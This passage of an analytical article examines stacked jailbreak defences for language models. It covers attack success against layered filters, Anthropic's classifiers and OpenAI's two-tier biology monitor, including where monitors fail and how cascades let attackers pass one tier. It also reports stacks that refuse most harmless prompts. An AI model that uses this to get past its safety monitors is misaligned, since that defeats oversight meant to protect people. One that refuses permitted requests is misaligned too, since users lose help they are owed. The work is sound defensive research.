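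The measured figure was higher than the prediction in every stack where the layers had room to disagree. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between layers, which nobody can see by testing them separately. Chance may explain much of it, however. Because the attack is random, a request can succeed in one run and fail in the next with no safeguard present. Suppose two layers do nothing at all. The attacker succeeds on 74% of requests in each separate test, and φ between the tests is 0.62. The share that succeeds in both is then

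0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

So the method would predict 67% for a pair of useless layers whose true figure is 74%. The table shows almost exactly the same gap for the two probes. For six useless layers, the fitted difficulty model gives a prediction of about 48%, or about 55% if the spread of difficulty is increased until φ reaches 0.62. The reported prediction was 47%. Intersecting separate tests therefore seems to count attacks that failed by chance as protection from the layers.

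Either way, the practical advice is to attack the assembled stack before relying on it. Yang, whose fixed-sample study had no adaptive attacker, also advises measuring the whole stack.

On Llama-2, the six layers let through 6.3% of attacks. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the best single layer let through 5.3%. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts. Its true rate could still be about 1%, or somewhat higher, because the attempts were only 100 different requests, each tried three times.

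### The attacker who rewrites prompts

The guard model performed very well against the search attacker, but it let through 19% against the rewriting attacker, about six times as many, even though the rewriting attacker tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. With no safeguard, the rewriting attacker succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard model made very little difference. The refusal prompt was useless against the search attacker but was the most effective safeguard against the rewriting attacker, letting through 7%.

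A real attacker can use both methods. In the 300 attempts against the guard model, only the search attacker succeeded in 6, only the rewriting attacker in 55, and both in 3, so at least one succeeded in 64 attempts, or 21%. A developer who tested only with the search attacker would have estimated a success rate of 3%.

Which layer is strongest depends on the attacker, and this also affects how well the stack performs. Its 2% attack success rate was measured with the search attacker, against which the guard model provided nearly all the protection, so other attackers may succeed much more often. The refusal prompt might still be worth including, because it could stop attacks that the guard model misses.

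The correlation results held up better. Two runs of the rewriting attacker against the unprotected model had an average φ of 0.30. Only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded that, by 0.03. Difficulty explained 48% of the association, down from 71%.

### Harmless requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the stack 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to one of the harmful requests. They counted every failure to answer as a false refusal, including refusals by the model itself. The next table shows the results for Vicuna.

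| Configuration | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 26% |
| Middle probe alone | 26% |
| Refusal prompt alone | 39% |
| Seven layers, predicted by combining separate tests | 60% |
| Seven layers, predicted if refusals were independent | 81% |
| Seven layers, measured | 83% |

The separate tests implied 60% because many of the layers refused the same prompts. The assembled stack refused every prompt that any layer had refused alone, plus another 23. Two of the safeguards probably explain the extra refusals. The refusal prompt changes the model's instructions and scrambling changes the user's text, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. These changes also alter the activations that the probes read.

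Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack stopped two more of 300 attacks but refused 57 more of 100 harmless prompts. That would be a very poor trade-off for almost any operator. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the stack refused 398.

These prompts are much harder than ordinary requests, so the stack would refuse less than 83% of ordinary traffic. The thresholds also transferred badly. The middle probe, set to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of these prompts. An operator should therefore set thresholds using harmless requests about sensitive subjects as well as general ones, and measure false refusals again once the stack is complete. Bhowmik also argues for checking an assembled stack, because the fault in his stacked memory filters caused a crash, but a silent fault could have looked like a valid result.

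Llama-2 was not useful for measuring the drawbacks of stacking because it refused half of the 100 matched prompts even without safeguards. With all seven safeguards, it refused all 100.

### What changed after the first version

The August version reached the opposite conclusion about the six-layer stack, that predictions from separate tests overestimate how many attacks get through. Those tests predicted 19%, and the direct attack achieved 0%. In the November version, 57% got through, more than predicted. The 0% in August meant only that the search had failed to find a prompt that passed all six layers, which is easy to mistake for a strong defence.

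Part of the problem was how the researchers had set the thresholds. In the August version's main results, they used the same 100 harmless prompts to set the thresholds and later to count false refusals. When they set the thresholds on 805 outside instructions instead, the search attacker's success against the odd-token filter rose from 35% to 64%, and false refusals with the middle probe rose from 8% to 26%.

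The August version also ran each search only once, and some searches shared the same random choices. If two safeguards have no effect, searches that share random choices are identical, and their results agree for that reason alone. The new version gives every search its own random choices, repeats each search three times and adds the control with no safeguard. The August version recommended φ for choosing which layers to combine, but the new version finds that, with this sample and attacker, designers can't use φ to identify which layers are near-substitutes.

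Even two runs on Llama-2 would have misled the researchers. After the second, the control was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but the third run overturned that.

One calculation from the August version still illustrates how the decision rule affects results, although its exact figures are unreliable. The researchers combined the verdicts of the seven layers and varied how many had to block an attack. With one required, 1% of attacks succeeded and the stack refused 52% of harmless prompts. With two, the figures were 19% and 30%, and with three they were 43% and 11%. The guard model was the only strong layer, so when the rule required a second layer to block, attacks that the guard model caught could still succeed if the weak layers missed them.

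The answers were also hard to grade. A language model labeled them as harmful or not, and one of the researchers checked 618 of them, chosen mainly because the model's label was uncertain. The researcher labeled 494 of these as harmful, compared with 402 under the automated grading. Using the researcher's labels raises the measured attack success by up to six percentage points, depending on the safeguard, but doesn't change the conclusion about correlation.

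The larger limitation is the choice of models. Both have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and Vicuna in particular is easy to jailbreak. Current models refuse more reliably, and the detectors around them are often better than the ones in this stack. The study also tests only single prompts, not longer conversations, and uses one set of 100 requests. It is good evidence that predictions from separate tests can be wrong and that weak layers can add many false refusals and little security, but its percentages are a poor guide to how a current commercial system would perform.

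McKenzie and colleagues built a stack and attacked it themselves. Ordinary attacks had a 0% success rate, but an attack aimed at each layer in turn succeeded 71% of the time. They recommend uniform refusals and private guard models, which are meant to stop an attacker from working on one layer at a time.

### Newer tests by defenders

Defenders have also published more encouraging results. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations drawn from 15 defences against five attacks, which they selected from 19 because they worked well on unprotected models. The table shows the effect of adding four input filters one at a time under the any-flag rule. The last column shows the change in the quality of the model's answers to ordinary questions, as judged by another language model.

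| Input filters | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a guard model | 80% | −9.6% |
| The same, plus PromptGuard, a much smaller one | 87% | −9.6% |
| The same, plus a larger guard model | 94% | −9.9% |
| The same, plus a filter for improbable text | 95% | −11.5% |

Here the second and third filters were worth adding. Alone, PromptGuard cut attack success by 54% and the larger guard model cut it by 70%. If the three guard models failed independently, about 2.8% of the original attack success would remain, compared with the 5.8% that Luo and Han measured. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over several attacks and two models, but it suggests that the guard models' misses overlapped only partly. The fourth filter added about one percentage point of protection and reduced answer quality more than the second and third together.

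They then tested three recommended stacks on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The smallest stack, WildGuard with PromptGuard, cut attack success by 90% on the first model and 85% on the second, and refused 3 of 250 harmless prompts on each. The largest stack had five guard models and also changed the prompt before passing it on. It cut attack success by 100% and 96%, but refused 19 and 20 of the 250 harmless prompts, or about 8%, compared with 83% in the seven-layer test. The prompts and safeguards differed between the tests, so the gap has several possible causes, but a large stack need not refuse most harmless requests.

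Luo and Han did not adapt their attacks to the stacks, which is the main reason for caution about their results. They chose attacks that worked on unprotected models and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Their results therefore show how stacking performs against known attacks, which is useful to an operator because many attackers reuse published methods. An attacker who develops prompts against the stack itself would probably succeed more often.

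How much attackers gain by adapting to a defence depends on the system. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a layered defence against prompt injection. It stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and 87% of attacks designed to break it, so adaptation roughly doubled the attacker's success rate, from 6% to 13%. None of 12 adaptive attempts to make the system authorise an action succeeded, but that is too few attempts to show much on their own.

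*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adapted 20 inputs to evade one detector in a stack, and the full stack caught all 20. This is the benefit people hope for from a second layer, but an attacker who knew about the other detectors would have tried to evade them too. In a different test, with reworded injections inside long business documents, the same stack caught only 22 of 30 inputs. The paper warns against treating the perfect score as proof that nobody can beat the stack.

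A single layer is sometimes enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That filter probably had an easier task than most guardrails, because an operator can list the secrets that must not appear in a response, but no one can list every dangerous answer.

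Adding a defence can also help the attacker. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences that act on the input and found that every one designed for single prompts increased attack success in at least one setting. The largest effect in the study was an increase. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw a possible case with their scrambling safeguard on Llama-2. The attacker who faced the safeguard succeeded on 50% of requests, compared with 15% for the attacker who faced none. Most of that difference arose because the search against scrambling happened to find stronger prompts. When the researchers tested one set of these prompts, 42% succeeded without scrambling and 53% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

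Testing every layer with and without the others would reveal such effects, but only for the kind of attack tested. *Breaking the Assumptions* also compared single prompts with attacks spread over several turns. The single-prompt results did not predict how the defences would do in a conversation for any of the six models.

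## What deployed systems show

Anthropic and OpenAI test the stacks around their commercial models by paying people to break them. These stacks guard much stronger models than Vicuna and Llama-2, and the attackers can adapt for days or weeks. Both companies look mainly for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get useful answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. Someone building a weapon would need many answers, so the companies worry less about a jailbreak that gets only one.

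### Anthropic's input and output classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked the prompt, and the other checked the response as the model generated it and could stop it at any point. Either could block, so the stack followed the any-flag rule. The model's own refusals were a third layer. Language models generated the training examples for both classifiers from one written list of permitted and forbidden topics, so the two shared a policy and a source of data.

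Anthropic invited 405 people to attack this stack, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

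Partial answers can still help an attacker. The best red-teamer got six fully detailed answers out of ten, and Sharma and colleagues use this result in a simple calculation for a project with many steps. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. If an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, each step succeeds 77% of the time on average. A ten-step project then succeeds 7% of the time, compared with 60% using an unprotected language model. The calculation is only an illustration because it treats steps as independent and leaves out the chance to recover from mistakes.

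For a later version, the researchers used smaller classifiers and set both thresholds together, within limits on the whole system's false refusals. This version refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but those jailbreaks were not adapted in response to the classifiers' verdicts. When Anthropic let the public attack a classifier-guarded model in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

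### Adding the layers one at a time

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts with different layers in place. This test, called an ablation, is the most direct evidence on stacking from either company. The last column is the share of the remaining attacks that each new layer stopped.

| Layers in place | Attack success | Stopped by the new layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | 16% | – |
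| Model trained to refuse | 14% | 13% |
| The same, plus the input classifier | 2% | 86% |
| The same, plus the output classifier | 0.5% | 75% |

The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had passed every earlier layer, so it was well worth having on these prompts. We can't calculate the miss correlation (φ) without knowing the output classifier's miss rate alone. For example, if it catches 75% of attacks alone, its misses are independent of the other layers' misses, but if it catches 90%, they are positively correlated.

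The result has two weaknesses. First, these classifiers belong to the version that refused 44% of traffic, and the researchers did not separate the false refusals by layer, so a single classifier with a lower threshold might have done as well for the same number of false refusals. Second, the prompts were unusual, since even the model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of them. The researchers think red-teamers often reworded the questions so much that they were no longer asking for anything harmful.

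### Four arrangements compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared four arrangements that Anthropic built one after another. The table includes the two results from the exchange classifier described earlier, which reads the prompt and response together. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The table shows computation relative to the first arrangement.

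| Arrangement | Decision rule | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Any-flag | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Single detector | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Escalation cascade (all-flag) | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | Escalation, then a combined score | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

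The all-flag cascade had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the any-flag pair. Both detectors in the cascade saw the whole exchange, and Anthropic had built them from newer models, so the result suggests that detector quality can matter more than the rule, not that the all-flag rule is better. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

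The fourth arrangement, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, follows neither rule exactly. As in any cascade, the first detector, here the probe, releases exchanges that score below its threshold. For the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A high probe score can therefore block an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed. In a month of real traffic, about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

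Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth arrangement, for rewards of up to $35,000, and found one serious vulnerability. This is the lowest rate of the four, but one event is very little evidence. At the cascade's rate, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many queries. Even at the rate of the original input and output classifiers, we would expect 3.7, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. We therefore can't conclude that the fourth arrangement is the strongest, but Anthropic cut the computation by over 96% without an obvious loss of protection.

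The test also changed between arrangements. Anthropic guarded different Claude models, replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards. It also began giving red-teamers practice questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes make an attack easier, and others make the results harder to compare in ways nobody has measured.

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears on whether shared training data makes detectors miss the same inputs. Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming with a probe and two separate classifiers, all trained on examples from the same source. The probe's scores correlated less with the stronger classifier's scores than the weaker classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the stronger classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone, and the improvement was larger than from averaging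 the two classifiers' scores.

Two detectors trained on the same data can thus complement each other if one reads activations and the other reads text. This is consistent with Yang's finding that adding a rule layer to a judge helped more than adding a second judge. But the exchanges were a fixed sample, and the researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs. They also measured the correlation between scores, which is only a rough guide to how often both detectors miss the same attack.

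### What OpenAI's two tiers catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier monitor around a model that can browse the web and run programs. A fast classifier first decides whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model checks it against a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. OpenAI used the same two detectors for GPT-5.

OpenAI calls these protections defence in depth and writes that an attacker would have to bypass the model's refusals and all layers of the monitor. The attacker does have to bypass both the refusals and the monitor as a whole, because either can stop a harmful answer. But the monitor's two tiers form an escalation cascade, which acts as an all-flag rule, so the attacker needs to get past only one of them.

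OpenAI reports a recall, the share of relevant items caught, of 96.0% for the topic classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning model. If both figures applied to the same harmful items, and both tiers had to flag an item for the cascade to catch it, the cascade would catch between 79.8% and 83.8% of them, depending on how many items both tiers miss.

| Overlap between the tiers' misses | Calculation | Caught | Missed |
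|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible (best case) | min(0.960, 0.838) | 83.8% | 16.2% |
| Independent misses | 0.960 × 0.838 | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| None (worst case) | 0.960 + 0.838 − 1 | 79.8% | 20.2% |

The three results are close because the first tier misses so little, so OpenAI would gain little by changing how the tiers' misses overlap. A perfect topic classifier would raise the share caught to 83.8%, while a perfect reasoning model would raise it to 96%.

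OpenAI measured the two figures on different test sets, however, so the table is only a rough guide. The first tier recognised 96% of the biology-related content in a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic. Attackers have a reason to hide the subject of a request, and the cascade can only catch what its first tier escalates. The 83.8% probably understates how well the second tier handles ordinary harmful requests, because its test set included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. The monitor also checks the user's messages, tool results and the final answer, so it may get several chances to catch the same attack.

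The overlap between the monitor's misses and the model's own failures matters much more. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates in relevant fields, the agent's model responded safely 87.9% of the time, leaving 12.1% for the monitor to catch. If the monitor's misses are independent of the model's failures, it misses 19.6% of those, and 2.4% of all the prompts get a harmful answer through. That share rises to 12.1% if the monitor misses every prompt on which the model fails, and falls to zero if it catches them all. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, calls the model's training and the monitor moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may have more success than these tests suggest.

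### Attacks that got past the model

OpenAI hired 19 biologists to test GPT-5, and they reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. Three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon, and the monitoring layer would have blocked all three.

In a larger campaign on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful ones, which used six techniques. OpenAI examined ten examples of each technique and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two contained nothing harmful and had been graded as successes by mistake.

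These figures suggest that the monitor catches most attacks that get past the model's refusals. The effective sample is smaller than the number of examples, though, because ten examples of one technique tend to succeed or fail together. If we count only the six techniques, the monitor could miss as many as 39% of such techniques and still have a 5% chance of catching all six. OpenAI also tested only finished attacks, so the figures don't show how well the monitor stops attackers who revise their prompts after it blocks them.

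The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had more opportunity to study the monitor. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biology and the monitor's written reasoning, and turned off some protections for the institute's testers. Testers with that access can work on one layer at a time. In four rounds of testing on earlier models and safeguards, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. On GPT-5, they found several jailbreaks that got past the model but not the monitor, and one that got past every layer.

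FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and found no complete jailbreak that gave high-quality answers. In 40 hours on ChatGPT agent, it found three attacks that beat some layers. It warned that the system relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure. OpenAI reports that in 80 hours on GPT-5, FAR.AI found one attack that might have passed the whole monitoring system, but the answers were much worse.

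Attacks on classifiers can also leave the attacker with poorer answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An extra layer can therefore be useful even if it only forces attackers to use methods that make the answers worse. However, one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, and attackers may find others that reduce it even less.

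### OpenAI's newer stacks

OpenAI kept the two tiers for GPT-5.6 and extended the topic classifier to cybersecurity, according to NeuralTrust, a security vendor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer stack that keeps the activation classifiers introduced with GPT-5.6. If the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response while a separate check decides whether to continue.

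The activation classifier and the check form a second cascade. If either cascade can block an answer, an attacker has to get past at least one detector in each. This should help more than adding a third tier to the original cascade, which could only release more content. The benefit would be much smaller if the same reasoning model made the final decision in both cascades, because an attack that got past that model would get past both.

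For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is separation in Littlewood and Strigini's sense, which can at best make the two layers' misses independent. OpenAI would have to run the refusals and the classifiers on the same attacks and count the attacks that both miss to find out how well the separation works.

The model's own refusals have also improved, and this alone could explain any increase in the time needed to attack the complete system. That makes it harder to credit the additional classifiers. In tests without external monitors, unsafe responses to OpenAI's most severe biology prompts fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while refusals of harmless biology prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

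### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the best-known figure on attacker effort. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later of two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

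The time skilled people need to find a way through measures an attacker's effort more directly than a miss rate on a fixed sample does. A rise from minutes to hours would probably deter casual users. It would not stop a determined group, at least if the group had the institute's skills and nobody closed its accounts. The increase applies only to some models and some kinds of harm, and protection still varies between companies.

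The figure provides little evidence about stacking. Between two releases, a developer may retrain the model, improve a classifier, lower its threshold or add a layer. The testers also learn from earlier work, which could make the second search faster and hide some of the improvement. To measure the effect of one layer, the institute would have to give equally skilled teams the same model with and without that layer.

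Discovery times can be misleading, as Anthropic's results show. Four universal jailbreaks against the separate input and output classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find. Cunningham and colleagues report only one such jailbreak against the single exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The time rose almost fourfold even though the number of classifiers fell from two to one. These hours are self-reported, cover only five successes, and exclude the time spent by people who searched and found nothing.

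### Bans, rate limits and patches

Red-teamers in a bounty programme can usually fail as often as they like, but an ordinary user who keeps trying may lose their account. OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal review process. The process flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The red-teamers were attacking intensively and had little reason to hide it, so a careful attacker might keep an account for longer.

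Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how many accounts an attack might take. Red-teamers on its fourth arrangement sent about 114 queries an hour, and the only serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. At that rate, the red-teamer who found it would have sent about 3,400 queries. Anthropic counted only red-teamers who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, so at least 170 of those queries were probably blocked. If a company banned users after five blocks, as in the earlier invented example, the attacker would have needed about 34 accounts. A limit of 20 queries an hour would have lengthened the search from 30 hours to 170 for someone using one account at a time.

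In the Gray Swan campaign, the system blocked attackers once every four messages on average. The attackers submitted one successful jailbreak for every 102 attempts. If each attempt took a single message, they were blocked about 26 times per success, and the successful jailbreaks still had to get past the monitor. OpenAI similarly expects that developing the UK institute's complete jailbreak would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban.

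A company can also make later attempts harder without closing the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. For GPT-5, it could hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor had checked them. Businesses that offer GPT-5 to their own customers can attach an identifier to each customer, so OpenAI can ban an attacker without cutting off the business. OpenAI may also ask these businesses for identity or payment details, which makes replacement accounts harder to get.

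Patching limits how long a successful attack stays useful. OpenAI looks for new jailbreaks in its own traffic, on social media and through a bounty programme, then updates its monitors or retrains the model. If an attack takes 30 hours to develop and works for 180 days, the attacker has done ten minutes of work per day of access. If OpenAI patches it after three days, the figure is ten hours. This matters for biological weapons because OpenAI expects an attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months. Patching doesn't stop attacks that OpenAI never discovers, and attacks kept private are harder to discover than published ones.

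The software around the detectors also needs testing. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak, reported during Anthropic's first bounty programme, to a programming error. The output classifier had flagged the responses correctly, but the system then sent the user up to 128 more tokens.
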